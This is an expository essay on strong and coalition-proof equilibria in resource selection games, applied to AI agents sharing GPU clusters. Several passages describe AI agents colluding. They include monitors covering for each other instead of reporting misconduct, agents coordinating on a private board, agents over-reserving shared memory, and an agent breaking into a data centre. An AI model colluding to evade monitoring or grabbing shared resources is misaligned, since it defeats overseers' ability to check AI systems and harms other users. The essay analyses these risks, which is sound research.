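# Strong and Coalition-Proof Equilibria in Resource Selection Games, and Collusion Among AI Agents

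## Shared resources, joint policies and the meanings of collusion

A resource selection game is a mathematical model of crowding. Each agent picks one resource from a common list, such as a road, a server or a queue, and each resource serves its users worse as more agents pick it. Unlike most games, every resource selection game has at least one outcome where no group of agents can change their choices together and make every member strictly better off. This matters to anyone who runs many AI agents on common hardware or lets them compete in one market. Such agents may be able to coordinate, and their operator would like to give them instructions that no group among them has reason to abandon. Whether the theory helps depends on what the operator means by collusion, which different fields define differently.

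### Agents and GPU pools

Suppose six AI agents each have a computing job to run, and the company deploying them owns three pools of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation). Each agent sends its job to one pool. The pools differ in speed, and every pool slows down as more jobs are sent to it.

In an autumn 2026 experiment close to this situation, Huang, Wang and colleagues (*RSI Arena*, 2026) asked ten AI agents to train language models on one shared cluster of 64 GPUs. Each agent could hold up to 16 GPUs at a time, so ten full allotments would have required 160. One job that needed eight GPUs waited in the queue for 30 hours and 43 minutes. On one machine, an agent ran four small jobs that each reserved 120 GB of memory, which left four GPUs idle and blocked another agent's job. Memory reservations did not count against an agent's budget, and eight of the ten agents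 had been making large ones until Huang and colleagues imposed a cap. The agents worked in separate sandboxes and got in each other's way without any agreement, simply by looking after their own jobs.

*BeLLMan* (Reddy, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) also provides direct evidence that a shared GPU server slows as it fills. The researchers sent requests for summaries to a language model running on eight GPUs, at a series of fixed rates for ten minutes each. At 2.4 requests per second and above, the waiting time kept growing throughout each run. In a further run with a varying rate, delays rose sharply during a peak of 2.5 requests per second, but only slightly during a later, shorter peak of 1.5. The slowdown is therefore mild at first and then severe. The basic model assumes only that more traffic does not make the service faster, which was true in these tests.

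In game theory, the six agents are called players, and an agent's action is its choice of pool. The load of a pool is the number of agents using it. An agent's cost is whatever it wants to keep low, here the hours until its job finishes, and depends only on which pool it picks and that pool's load. Feldman and Tennenholtz define a resource selection game in these terms in *Structured Coalitions in Resource Selection Games* (2010), and they also assume that cost never falls as load rises. Resource selection games are a kind of congestion game. In congestion games generally, a player may pick several resources at once and incurs the cost of each, as a driver does when a route uses many stretches of road.

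An outcome consists of one action for each agent. It is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can lower its own cost by changing its action while the others keep theirs.

### Rosenthal's potential

In 1973 the economist Robert Rosenthal proved that every congestion game has a Nash equilibrium in pure actions, which means that each agent makes a definite choice and does not randomise. The proof works by attaching a single number, now known as the potential, to every outcome. Write $c_r(k)$ for the cost that resource $r$ imposes on each of its users at load $k$, and $n_r$ for its current load. For each resource, add the costs at load 1, load 2 and so on up to the current load. Then sum over the resources:

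$$\Phi = \sum_r \big[\, c_r(1) + c_r(2) + \dots + c_r(n_r) \,\big]$$

Now let one agent move from resource $r$ to resource $s$ while everyone else stays put. The load of $r$ drops by one, so the bracket for $r$ loses its last term, $c_r(n_r)$, which is exactly what the mover was paying. The load of $s$ rises to $n_s + 1$, so the bracket for $s$ gains the term $c_s(n_s + 1)$, which is exactly what the mover pays now. No other term changes. Hence

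$$\Delta\Phi = c_s(n_s + 1) - c_r(n_r) = \text{the mover's new cost} - \text{the mover's old cost}.$$

A move that saves the mover two hours therefore lowers the potential by two. With finitely many agents and resources, there are finitely many outcomes, so at least one has the lowest potential. That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, because a single agent that gained by leaving it would lower the potential further, which is impossible.

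The same reasoning gives a way to find an equilibrium. If agents move one at a time, in any order, and each move lowers the mover's own cost, the potential falls at every step. The process therefore never returns to an earlier outcome and must stop, which it can do only when no agent can lower its cost by moving. This argument requires that a resource's cost depend only on its load and be the same for all its users, but the cost need not rise with load.

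For example, suppose pool A takes 2 hours for every job it holds, so its users wait 2 hours at load 1, 4 hours at load 2, and so on. Pool B takes 3 hours per job and pool C takes 4. All six agents begin in the fastest pool, A.

| Move | Loads of A, B, C | Mover's cost before and after | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6, 0, 0 | – | 42 |
| One agent goes from A to B | 5, 1, 0 | 12 → 3 | 33 |
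| One agent goes from A to C | 4, 1, 1 | 10 → 4 | 27 |
| One agent goes from A to B | 3, 2, 1 | 8 → 6 | 25 |

At the end, the agents in A and B wait 6 hours each and the agent in C waits 4. Nobody moves, because any agent that switched pools alone would wait longer. An agent that left A would wait 9 hours in B or 8 in C, one that left B would wait 8 hours in A or C, and the agent in C would wait 8 hours in A or 9 in B.

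The final potential is 25, while the total waiting time is 34 hours. The potential tracks only the incentive of an agent moving alone. When two agents move at once, the change in potential generally doesn't equal the sum of the changes in their waiting times, because each agent also affects how long the other waits. Rosenthal's argument therefore leaves open whether a group could do better by moving together. It also leaves open whether real AI agents would reach an equilibrium. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, found that language-model agents sharing a network tended to cooperate instead of settling at an equilibrium.

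### Joint policies and coalitions

An operator can coordinate the agents by issuing a joint policy, a rule that tells every agent what to do in each situation. In the example above, one joint policy is that agents 1 to 3 use pool A, agents 4 and 5 use pool B, and agent 6 uses pool C. This is somewhat unfair, since agent 6 always waits two hours less than the others. A joint policy may also use shared randomness. For example, the operator could draw lots for the places every morning. Each agent would then wait 5 hours and 40 minutes on average, and no agent could gain by disobeying the draw on its own.

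*COAST* (2026) proposes a scheduler of this kind for large computing systems. It treats each job in a batch as a player whose action is a start time. The platform centrally computes recommended start times for all the jobs, weighing carbon emissions, waiting time and congestion. A job that runs for hours occupies several consecutive time slots, so the model resembles a general congestion game more than a resource selection game.

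A coalition is any group of agents that can choose its actions together while the others keep to theirs. A Nash equilibrium requires only that no agent can gain by deviating alone, so coalitions of two or more may still be able to gain. With ten agents, the number in *RSI Arena*, there are 1,013 such coalitions. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, use the Prisoner's Dilemma to illustrate the problem. In their version, each player earns 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 1 and the other player earns nothing. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switched to cooperation alone would drop from 0.2 to zero. But if both players switched together, each would earn 0.6, three times as much as before.

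Groups can also matter in resource selection games, though more subtly. Suppose three agents choose between two identical queues. *A Framework for Exploring Social Interactions in Multiagent Decision-Making for Two-Queue Systems* (2026) includes a short proof that a split between two such queues is a Nash equilibrium exactly when their loads differ by at most one, so two agents in the first queue and one in the second is stable against any agent moving alone. Feldman and Tennenholtz examine this case with costs of 1, 2 and 3 at loads of one, two and three. Either agent in the first queue could switch, but its cost would stay at 2, so it has no reason to. If the two act together, however, one can switch at no loss to itself and cut its partner's cost from 2 to 1, while the third agent's cost rises from 1 to 2. Strong equilibrium, the standard notion of stability against groups, counts only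 deviations in which every member of the group strictly gains, so the original split is still a strong equilibrium.

### Three meanings of collusion

Many people would say that the pair in the queue had colluded. They might mean any of three things, and any one of these can easily be true without the others.

In game theory, collusion most naturally means that a coalition jointly deviates from a given outcome or joint policy and its members profit. The definition places no condition on how the deviation affects anyone else. Suppose two agents each reserve far more memory than they need and so delay each other's jobs. If they agree to stop, both finish sooner and no third agent loses anything. This is a profitable joint deviation, so it counts as collusion under this definition, even though their operator would welcome it.

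Economists and lawyers usually use "collusion" to mean joint conduct that harms outsiders, with price-fixing as the typical case. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives the usual definition as a coordinated departure from rules or norms to gain an advantage at the expense of others. Collusion may be explicit, with meetings or messages, or tacit, where firms merely watch and match one another's moves. For example, many petrol stations in Germany adopted adaptive pricing algorithms from 2017 onwards. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors, and by 9% across all markets with more than one. The evidence comes from prices and not from inside the algorithms, but Hammond and colleagues think it strongly suggests that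 the algorithms had adapted to collude. The station owners gained from the higher margins, and drivers paid for them. Such conduct does not have to be a deviation from an established pattern, because once high prices have settled in, the stations harm drivers by keeping to the pattern.

A third meaning, common in work on AI safety, is a coordinated departure from what the designer wanted. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, turn it into a measurement. They give a team of agents a common objective $F$, a score for the team's combined choices, and take as a benchmark the score that the team reaches when it works as intended. A coalition of two or more agents is collusive to degree $\Delta$ if its choices bring the score down by at least $\Delta$:

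$$F(\text{intended outcome}) - F(\text{outcome with the coalition's choices}) \ge \Delta$$

In one of their simulations, set in a classroom, two agents with a private channel plan to leave the heavy work on a poster to the others. They are judged by the damage to the joint task. The inequality has no term for what the coalition's members gain, so a coalition could satisfy it and end up worse off. For the same reason, the score alone cannot distinguish deliberate collusion from a mistake, and Nakamura and colleagues also have a language model read the agents' conversations for signs of collusion.

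*Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, argues that the word "collusion" always depends on a point of view. If an AI monitor catches another agent trying to break into a data centre and reports it to a human, the caught agent could complain that the monitor and the human had colluded against it. The essay drew the objection that collusion simply means a secret agreement. A reply in the same discussion cited a group of OpenAI agents that had coordinated on a private message board. Investigators found that these agents had rarely seemed motivated to hide anything from humans, yet people still described their conduct as collusion. Friends who plan a surprise party do keep a secret, and nobody accuses them of colluding. The essay's view seems right as a description of how people use the word. The word is still useful, but anyone who wants to prevent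 collusion has to state whose interests are at stake.

The most widely shared definition of AI collusion in the field is broad. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which the Cooperative AI Foundation published in February 2025, defines it as "unwanted cooperation between AI systems". The report lists collusion as one of three ways groups of AI agents fail, along with miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Collusion generally means secretive cooperation at someone else's expense, but Hammond and colleagues deliberately depart from that usage. It may be hard to ascribe any intent to a simple trading algorithm, and existing law may not cover what it does. The line between explicit and tacit collusion may also blur when agents communicate in ways quite unlike human speech.

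Their definition also covers agents whose interests align with one another but not with those of the people who deployed them. Such agents need no added incentive to cooperate. This case matters for safety because several schemes for supervising AI rely on one system checking another, and they may fail if the two cooperate. The definition thus includes both harm to outsiders and departures from the designer's purpose, but it does not address whether any coalition could profit by deviating. Because it is so broad, someone must decide case by case which cooperation is unwanted. Idowu and colleagues call this the boundary problem and list it as an open challenge.

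The existence theorems for resource selection games guarantee only that there is an outcome no coalition can leave with a strict gain for all its members. If the assumptions hold, this guarantee is useful to an operator who fears that a few agents will break a schedule to speed up their own jobs. A competition authority worried about collusion among drivers and a developer whose monitoring system might cover for the agent it watches have a different problem, because the outcome they fear may itself be one that no coalition wants to leave. Can a theorem about what groups of agents gain by deviating help people who worry about the harm those agents do to others, or to the purpose they were built for?

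## Strong and coalition-proof equilibrium: what each rules out

A strong equilibrium withstands every joint deviation that would benefit all members of the deviating group, including deals that the members would immediately break. A coalition-proof equilibrium only has to withstand deals that would last. More games have a coalition-proof equilibrium than a strong one, but the coalition-proof concept assumes that agents can talk to each other and cannot commit to what they agree. Software agents may not fit that assumption, because they can sometimes show each other their code and so might be able to commit.

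### Strong equilibrium

Most research on coalitions uses payoffs, which players want to be high, instead of costs, which they want to be low. A cost is simply a negative payoff. Write $u_i(x)$ for player $i$'s payoff at outcome $x$, and $(y_S, x_{-S})$ for the outcome in which the members of coalition $S$ switch to the actions $y_S$ while everyone else keeps to $x$. Then $x$ is a strong equilibrium if no coalition $S$ has actions $y_S$ such that

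$$u_i(y_S, x_{-S}) > u_i(x) \quad \text{for every member } i \text{ of } S.$$

Robert Aumann introduced strong equilibrium in 1959. In *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* (1960), he restated it in words and used it to describe a steady state in games that the same players repeat forever.

A coalition can have a single member, so every strong equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. A coalition can also include all the players, so no other outcome can be strictly better for everyone than a strong equilibrium. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no strong equilibrium, because mutual defection is worse for both players than mutual cooperation, and at every other outcome at least one player is cooperating and would earn more by defecting. Shared randomness does not create one, because under any joint policy that sometimes has a player cooperate, that player would do better by always defecting.

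Ruling out mutual defection on these grounds looks too strict. With the payoffs given earlier, if the two players agree to cooperate, each can raise their payoff from 0.6 to 1 by breaking the agreement while the other keeps it, and nothing stops them from doing so. Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, argue that such an agreement should not count against mutual defection, since the players who made it would not keep it.

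### Coalition-proof equilibrium

Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, proposed a remedy for settings where players can discuss their plans freely but cannot make binding commitments. Any meaningful agreement between such players has to be self-enforcing. The definition starts with one-player games and builds up to larger ones. Shinohara (2004), in *Coalition-proofness and Dominance Relations*, writes out the steps.

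With one player, an action is coalition-proof if no other action gives that player more.

With two players, an outcome is self-enforcing if each player's action is a best reply to the other's, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. It is also coalition-proof if no other Nash equilibrium gives both players strictly more.

With three players, each pair must be checked as well. Holding player 3's action fixed leaves players 1 and 2 with a two-player game, in which their actions must be coalition-proof. The same must be true of the other two pairs. *Coalitional Rationalizability* (Ambrus, 2006) puts this as a test. A three-player outcome is self-enforcing if it is a Nash equilibrium and no pair can move to another Nash equilibrium of its two-player game that is strictly better for both. It is coalition-proof if, in addition, no other self-enforcing outcome is strictly better for all three.

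The definition for larger games repeats the same step. An outcome is self-enforcing if every smaller group's actions are coalition-proof in the game that remains when the others' actions stay fixed. A self-enforcing outcome is coalition-proof if no other self-enforcing outcome is strictly better for everyone. Moreno and Wooders describe the same idea in terms of deviations. Any deviation by a single player counts, but a deviation by a larger group counts only if no smaller group within it has a further deviation that benefits its members and also counts.

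Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is coalition-proof. It is the only Nash equilibrium, so the two players have no self-enforcing alternative that they both prefer.

Every two-player game has a coalition-proof equilibrium if the players can randomise. For games with more players, Moreno and Wooders give a sufficient condition. Suppose we repeatedly delete every action that is worse than some alternative whatever the other players do, until no such actions remain. If one of the remaining outcomes is at least as good for every player as all the others, it is coalition-proof.

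### A game with no coalition-proof equilibrium

Moreno and Wooders also discuss a three-player game, taken from Ezra Einy and Bezalel Peleg, that has no coalition-proof equilibrium. Each player names one of the other two. If two players name each other, they share a prize of 5 and the third player gets nothing. Player 1 gets 3 when paired with player 2, player 2 gets 3 when paired with player 3, and player 3 gets 3 when paired with player 1. The partner gets 2 in each case. If no two players name each other, nobody gets anything.

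Consider any agreement that no player would leave on its own, including one that uses a shared random draw to decide whom each player is privately told to name. The three expected payoffs add up to at most 5, so the lowest is at most 5/3. Suppose it is player 1's. The players' positions are symmetric, so the argument is the same for the others. Players 1 and 3 can now agree to name each other, which gives them 2 and 3 respectively. Player 1 gains because 2 is more than 5/3. Player 3 gains too, because if it had already been getting 3 every time, player 2 would have had the lowest payoff.

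This deal is also self-enforcing. Player 3 has the highest payoff in the game. Player 1 could get more only by naming player 2 instead, which gives player 1 a payoff of 3 if player 2 names player 1 and nothing otherwise. But player 1 could have done this under the original agreement. If naming player 2 had given it more than 5/3 on average, player 1 would have broken that agreement on its own. The original agreement is therefore not coalition-proof. The same is true of every such agreement, so the game has no coalition-proof equilibrium, with or without shared randomness.

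Liu and colleagues state the same general result: even when players can correlate their actions, a three-player game may have no coalition-proof equilibrium. Their example, adapted from Bernheim and colleagues, has three players divide five coins by majority vote over rankings, with 3 coins for first place, 2 for second and none for last. Their proof works when the players cast definite votes, but it leaves out a case when votes are random. The outsider may sometimes vote for the ranking the deviating pair has chosen, and when that happens, a member who broke the deal would still collect its share. The partner game does not have this gap.

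Shared randomness can create stability, however. Moreno and Wooders describe a game in which three players each choose heads or tails. If all three match, players 1 and 2 each win a penny from player 3. Otherwise, players 1 and 2 each pay player 3 a penny. No Nash equilibrium in which the players choose independently is stable, because players 1 and 2 can do better by coordinating on the same side. But suppose players 1 and 2 toss a coin out of player 3's sight and both play the result, while player 3 picks at random. Everyone then breaks even on average, and no coalition can improve on this, so the agreement is both strong and coalition-proof.

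In another of their examples, shared randomness removes a coalition-proof equilibrium. Two firms simultaneously decide whether to enter a market with room for only one. If each enters with probability one half, each loses 0.5 on average. This is coalition-proof as long as the firms must randomise separately. If they can first announce their intentions, they can coordinate well enough to cut the expected loss to about 0.31, and neither then wants to deviate.

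Some behavior can be predicted even in a game with no coalition-proof equilibrium. Ambrus has three players vote on how to divide a dollar, and adds a reward of $100 for each player if all three propose giving everyone at least a quarter. The game has no coalition-proof equilibrium, because some pair can always agree on a better split of the remaining quarter for themselves. Yet the reward gives all three players an overwhelming reason to make generous proposals. Ambrus therefore looks for actions that a coalition would agree to avoid, instead of a single outcome that it would agree to play, and proves that this method always leaves at least one outcome in finite games.

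### How the notions relate

Every strong equilibrium is coalition-proof, because a coalition-proof equilibrium has to withstand fewer deviations. Every coalition-proof equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, because it still has to withstand every deviation by a single agent. The reverse is false in both cases. Mutual defection is coalition-proof but not strong. In the partner game, it is a Nash equilibrium for players 1 and 2 to name each other while player 3 names player 1, but this is not coalition-proof, because players 2 and 3 would both gain by pairing up.

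Two variants of strong equilibrium change which deviations an equilibrium must withstand. One of them, super-strong equilibrium, must also withstand deviations that help some members of a coalition and harm none. The two-and-one split between identical queues, described earlier, is strong but not super-strong.

A k-strong equilibrium only has to withstand coalitions of up to $k$ agents. It is a Nash equilibrium when $k = 1$ and a strong equilibrium when $k$ is the total number of agents. Kapron and Samieefar (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory*, consider this limit reasonable in practice because large coalitions are hard to form and coordinate. With ten agents, setting $k = 3$ reduces the number of coalitions of two or more to check from 1,013 to 165.

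| Notion | Coalitions considered | Deviations that count |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | Single agents | The agent gains |
| k-strong | Up to $k$ agents | Every member gains |
| Strong | Any size | Every member gains |
| Super-strong | Any size | Some member gains and none loses |
| Coalition-proof | Any size | Every member gains, and no smaller group of members would abandon the deal |

Limiting the size of coalitions and ignoring deals that would fall apart are separate conditions, and neither implies the other. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is coalition-proof but not 2-strong. Suppose instead that three agents each earn 1 if they all use an old protocol, 2 if they all use a new one, and nothing if they disagree. Staying with the old protocol is 2-strong, since no pair gains by switching without the third agent. It is not coalition-proof, because all three could switch together and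 none would want to go back.

Changing the meaning of "gain" so that more deviations count can only shrink the set of strong equilibria, because any super-strong equilibrium is strong. This isn't always true of coalition-proof equilibria, as a 1999 counterexample by the economists Hideo Konishi, Michel Le Breton and Shlomo Weber shows. The example, which Shinohara reproduces, has three players and two Nash equilibria in definite actions. The players' payoffs are −1, −1 and 5 at the low equilibrium and 0, 0 and 10 at the high equilibrium, so everyone prefers the high one. But if player 3 stays put at the high equilibrium, players 1 and 2 can move together to an outcome that gives them 1 and 0. Player 1 gains, player 2 loses nothing, and neither would want to move again alone.

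If every member of a coalition must strictly gain, this move does not count. The high equilibrium is then the only coalition-proof one, because all three players would gain by moving to it from the low equilibrium, and it is self-enforcing. If it is enough that one member gains and none loses, the move does count, and the high equilibrium is no longer self-enforcing. The players then cannot rely on it as an alternative to the low equilibrium, which becomes the only coalition-proof one.

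This happens because an outcome's coalition-proofness depends on the stability of its alternatives. A broader definition of gain makes each outcome easier to leave, but also leaves fewer stable alternatives to move to. Ambrus describes a similar problem, in which an outcome is coalition-proof only because the part of the game that everyone prefers has no coalition-proof outcome. Ties like player 2's are common when agents share identical machines, so anyone who calls an allocation coalition-proof should say which definition they used. However, Shinohara identifies a class of games, including standard models of competition between producers, in which every outcome that is coalition-proof under the broader definition is also coalition-proof under the strict one.

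### Communication, commitment and the reactions of outsiders

Both strong and coalition-proof equilibrium allow any group of agents to plan a deviation together. When a joint policy sends each agent a private instruction, it matters when the group can do this planning. Moreno and Wooders illustrate this with the game of Chicken, where two players each choose to yield or push on. If both yield, they earn 6 each. If only one yields, that player earns 2 and the other earns 7. If both push on, they earn nothing.

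Suppose a mediator picks one of the three outcomes other than a collision, with equal probability, and tells each player only its own part. Each player then earns 5 on average. They would each earn 5.25 from a lottery in which both yield half the time and each pushes on alone a quarter of the time, and neither would gain by disobeying it. If the players can talk before they receive instructions, they will agree to switch to this second lottery. If they can talk only afterwards, a player told to push on already expects 7 and has no reason to agree to any change. The first lottery is therefore coalition-proof under Einy and Peleg's definition, in which players plan deviations after receiving instructions, but not under Moreno and Wooders's, in which they plan them beforehand.

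Strong equilibrium also assumes that a coalition's members will keep their deal. This assumption is especially demanding in repeated games because, as *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2019) points out, it lets a deviating coalition commit to how it will behave in every future period. Coalition-proofness fits agents that can talk but cannot commit, since it assumes that members will break a deal whenever some of them can gain by a further deviation that would itself last.

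Finally, both notions assume that agents outside the coalition do not react, so under coalition-proofness only members of the deviating group can deviate again. Xue (1999), in *Negotiation-Proof Nash Equilibrium*, objects to this restriction and gives a three-player game in which one Nash equilibrium has payoffs of 2, 2 and 1. Players 1 and 2 can move together to an outcome that gives them 3 each and player 3 nothing. Neither would then deviate again, so the original outcome is not coalition-proof. But player 3 can respond by changing its own action, which brings its payoff back to 1 and cuts player 1's to 1. If player 1 foresees this, it will refuse to take part, so the original outcome may be more stable than the definition suggests.

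It may also be less stable. In another of Xue's games, a strong equilibrium gives every player a payoff of 2. Players 1 and 2 can move to an outcome where they still get 2 each and player 3 gets nothing. Neither of them gains from this move, so it does not count as a deviation under any of these notions. But player 3's best response then leads to payoffs of 3, 4 and 1, so players 1 and 2 can gain by leaving the strong equilibrium if they anticipate that response. Such reactions seem likely on a shared cluster, where agents can watch the queues and move their jobs.

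### Agents that can read each other's code

An agent that cannot simply promise to cooperate may still be able to prove that it will. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces this idea back at least to 1956, when the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can benefit from an irreversible commitment to a conditional choice. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz applied the idea to software. Each player submits a program, which reads the other programs' code and then picks an action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs instead of actions.

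The simplest example for the Prisoner's Dilemma is a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) credits this program to the economist Preston McAfee. If both players submit it, both cooperate and each earns 0.6. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects, and the player who deviated earns at most 0.2.

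This reverses the earlier result for the Prisoner's Dilemma. When players choose programs, mutual cooperation is a strong equilibrium because no single player can gain by changing its program and no outcome gives both players more than 0.6. Mutual defection was coalition-proof before only because the players could not trust each other to keep a deal. It no longer is, because the pair can switch to matching programs and neither will want to switch back.

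Cooperation that depends on identical code is fragile, because a trivial difference would end it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) studies programs that search for a mathematical proof of what the other will do. One such program, DupocBot, cooperates if it finds a proof, within a fixed length limit, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. No opponent can exploit it. The AI researcher Andrew Critch and colleagues proved in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot will both find the proof and cooperate if the limit is long enough, even though the reasoning seems circular, since each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other does.

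An enforceable contract can have a similar effect. If an outside party fines any defector 0.5, a lone defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets 0.5 instead of 1, which is less than the 0.6 it would get by cooperating. Cooperating is also better against a defector, because it yields zero while defecting yields −0.3. Both players would then keep an agreement to cooperate, even if neither could read the other's code.

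Some games, such as the partner game, have no strong equilibrium even when players commit to programs and all code is open. Whatever programs the three players submit, one of them earns at most 5/3 on average. That player and the partner who would get 3 by pairing with them can switch to programs that always name each other, and both gain regardless of what the third program does.

In other games, readable code may strengthen an agreement against coalitions, because outsiders' programs can detect a deviation and respond at once. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes how conditional programs can sustain, against single deviators, any feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player at least what it could secure alone, even if the game is played only once. This result does not automatically extend to deviations by groups. The definition of program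 equilibrium in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) applies to any number of players but covers only one player changing its program at a time.

An operator may want to prevent agents from cooperating. Duclaux and colleagues are concerned with safety methods in which AI systems check or challenge one another. Suppose two agents could each report the other's misconduct, and each would gain by reporting, but both would be better off if neither did. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which "defecting" means reporting and "cooperating" means covering for each other. The operator wants both to report, and that outcome is coalition-proof as long as the agents cannot commit to staying silent. It may no longer be coalition-proof once they can read each other's code.

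In practice, agents usually know something about each other but not everything. They may be able to question another model without seeing inside it, or know only that it comes from the same family. Duclaux and colleagues represent this by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more transparency increased how much cooperation an equilibrium could sustain and how much emerged in an evolutionary model, where programs that earn more become more common. The experiments suggest that an operator can make collusion harder by limiting what agents can learn about one another, but they involved only pairs of simple programs, so they do not show how larger groups of language models would behave.

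Limiting this information may not be enough if agents keep agreements that they could profitably break. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports of AI agents that ended their own runs to get information for others, apparently against their individual interests. An operator of such agents cannot assume that a deal will collapse just because one member would gain by leaving it, so a joint policy that is only coalition-proof would offer little protection.

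## Which resource games have strong equilibria

If each agent picks a single resource and crowding never makes a resource better, every Nash equilibrium is also a strong equilibrium. An operator who finds an allocation that no single agent wants to leave therefore need not check groups of agents. Strong equilibria still exist when agents have different preferences or bring jobs of different sizes, but coalitions can then gain by deviating from some Nash equilibria. A strong equilibrium is no longer guaranteed to exist when agents can combine resources freely, as many AI jobs require.

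### One resource per agent

Ron Holzman and Nissan Law-Yone proved this result in 1997. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz's *Strong and Correlated Strong Equilibria in Monotone Congestion Games* restates it for games where each agent may have its own list of permitted resources. The result therefore covers a cluster where some agents cannot use some of the pools.

The proof has two steps. Suppose a coalition deviates from a Nash equilibrium with loads $n_r$ and every member's cost strictly falls. Let $n'_r$ be the loads after the deviation.

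Suppose the load of some resource $s$ has risen. Then at least one member of the coalition must have moved to $s$ from another resource $r$. That member now shares $s$ with at least as many agents as if it had moved there alone, so

$$c_s(n'_s) \;\ge\; c_s(n_s + 1) \;\ge\; c_r(n_r).$$

The first inequality holds because additional users never lower a resource's cost. The second holds because the starting point was a Nash equilibrium, where no agent could gain by moving alone to $s$. The member's new cost is therefore at least as high as its old one, which contradicts the assumption that every member gains.

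So no load rises. Each agent uses exactly one resource before and after the deviation, so the total load is unchanged and no load can fall either. Every resource therefore costs the same as before. Since every member gains from the deviation, each must have moved to a cheaper resource. Take one that moved from $r$ to $s$. The load of $s$ is unchanged, so another member must have left $s$ for a cheaper resource. Someone must have left that resource as well, and so on. There are finitely many resources, so this sequence eventually repeats one. But the cost fell at every step, so that resource would have to be cheaper than itself, which is impossible.

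In the earlier example of three GPU pools, the agents settled with three in pool A, two in B and one in C, where they waited 6, 6 and 4 hours. Six agents can form 57 coalitions of two or more, but the theorem makes it enough to check the 12 moves that single agents could make. For example, an agent in A could gain by trading places with the agent in C, but the agent in C would refuse because it would then wait 6 hours instead of 4.

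Since coalition-proof equilibrium lies between Nash and strong equilibrium, all three are the same here. So is k-strong equilibrium for every $k$, which means an operator does not need to know how many agents might be working together. Finding a strong equilibrium is also easy, because agents that improve their positions one at a time will reach one. The problem is much harder in general games. Liu and colleagues cite a 2008 proof that even deciding whether a strong equilibrium exists is NP-complete for two players in symmetric positions, so no known method is fast in all cases.

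The theorem applies to coalitions whose members choose definite actions, cannot pay one another and must all strictly gain. The theorem fails without the last condition. Andelman, Feldman and Mansour (2009) point out in *Strong price of anarchy* that the earlier game with three agents and two identical queues has no super-strong equilibrium.

Gonczarowski and Tennenholtz (2016), in *A Hydraulic Approach to Equilibria of Resource Selection Games*, prove that every Nash equilibrium is again strong in a huge population of users who each add a negligible amount to the load. It is also super-strong, unless some resource keeps its equilibrium cost over a range of loads. Each resource also has the same cost in every Nash equilibrium, whereas with three agents and two queues either queue may be the slow one. Only an enormous coalition could make a difference in such a population, but Gonczarowski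 and Tennenholtz note that navigation apps such as Waze can already coordinate deviations on that scale.

### Agents with different preferences

So far, all users of a resource have had the same cost. In practice, one agent's job may run best on a pool with fast chips and another's on a pool with more memory. Konishi, LeBreton and Weber (1997), in *Equilibria in a model with partial rivalry*, prove that a strong equilibrium still exists if all agents choose from the same list and three conditions hold:

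- An agent's payoff depends on how many others use its resource, and not on who they are.
- It does not depend on how the remaining agents divide themselves among the other resources.
- It never rises when more agents join the resource.

If any of these conditions fails, there may not even be a Nash equilibrium in definite actions.

However, different preferences allow some Nash equilibria that are not strong. Suppose two agents choose between two pools, and a different pool suits each agent. Each needs 2 hours if it is alone in the pool that suits it, 3 hours if it is alone in the other pool, and 10 hours if they share. If each starts in the pool that suits the other, neither will move unilaterally, because it would then share a pool. But they can swap and save an hour each. Milchtaich (1998), in *Crowding Games are Sequentially Solvable*, gives a general version of this example.

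The first step of Holzman and Law-Yone's proof still works here, so a coalition that gains cannot have changed any resource's load. The second step fails because the same resource can be better for one agent than for another. A coalition can therefore gain, but only if its members swap resources with one another. Such a swap doesn't affect agents outside the coalition, and Milchtaich shows that it leads to another Nash equilibrium. An operator can thus start from any Nash equilibrium and let groups swap whenever all their members gain. Each swap helps some agents and hurts none, so the swapping must stop, and it can stop only at a strong equilibrium.

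A coalition that profits by leaving a Nash equilibrium in such a game has colluded in the game theorist's sense, but economists and lawyers would have nothing to object to, because the coalition cannot have harmed any outsider.

*Equivalence of strong and coalition-proof Nash equilibria in games without spillovers* (Le Breton, Konishi and Weber, 1996) identifies classes of games where the strong and coalition-proof equilibria coincide. The key property is that an agent's payoff moves in one direction as more agents make the same choice. The mismatched pair above fits this pattern. The pair's starting point is neither strong nor coalition-proof, because once the agents swap, neither would want to undo it.

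An operator can also let the agents choose in turn, each seeing the earlier choices and anticipating the later ones. Milchtaich proves that every strong equilibrium can arise in this way if the agents choose in the right order. A strong equilibrium cannot contain a ring of agents who each prefer the next one's place, because they would all move along by one. At least one agent must therefore prefer its own place to everyone else's, so it can safely go first.

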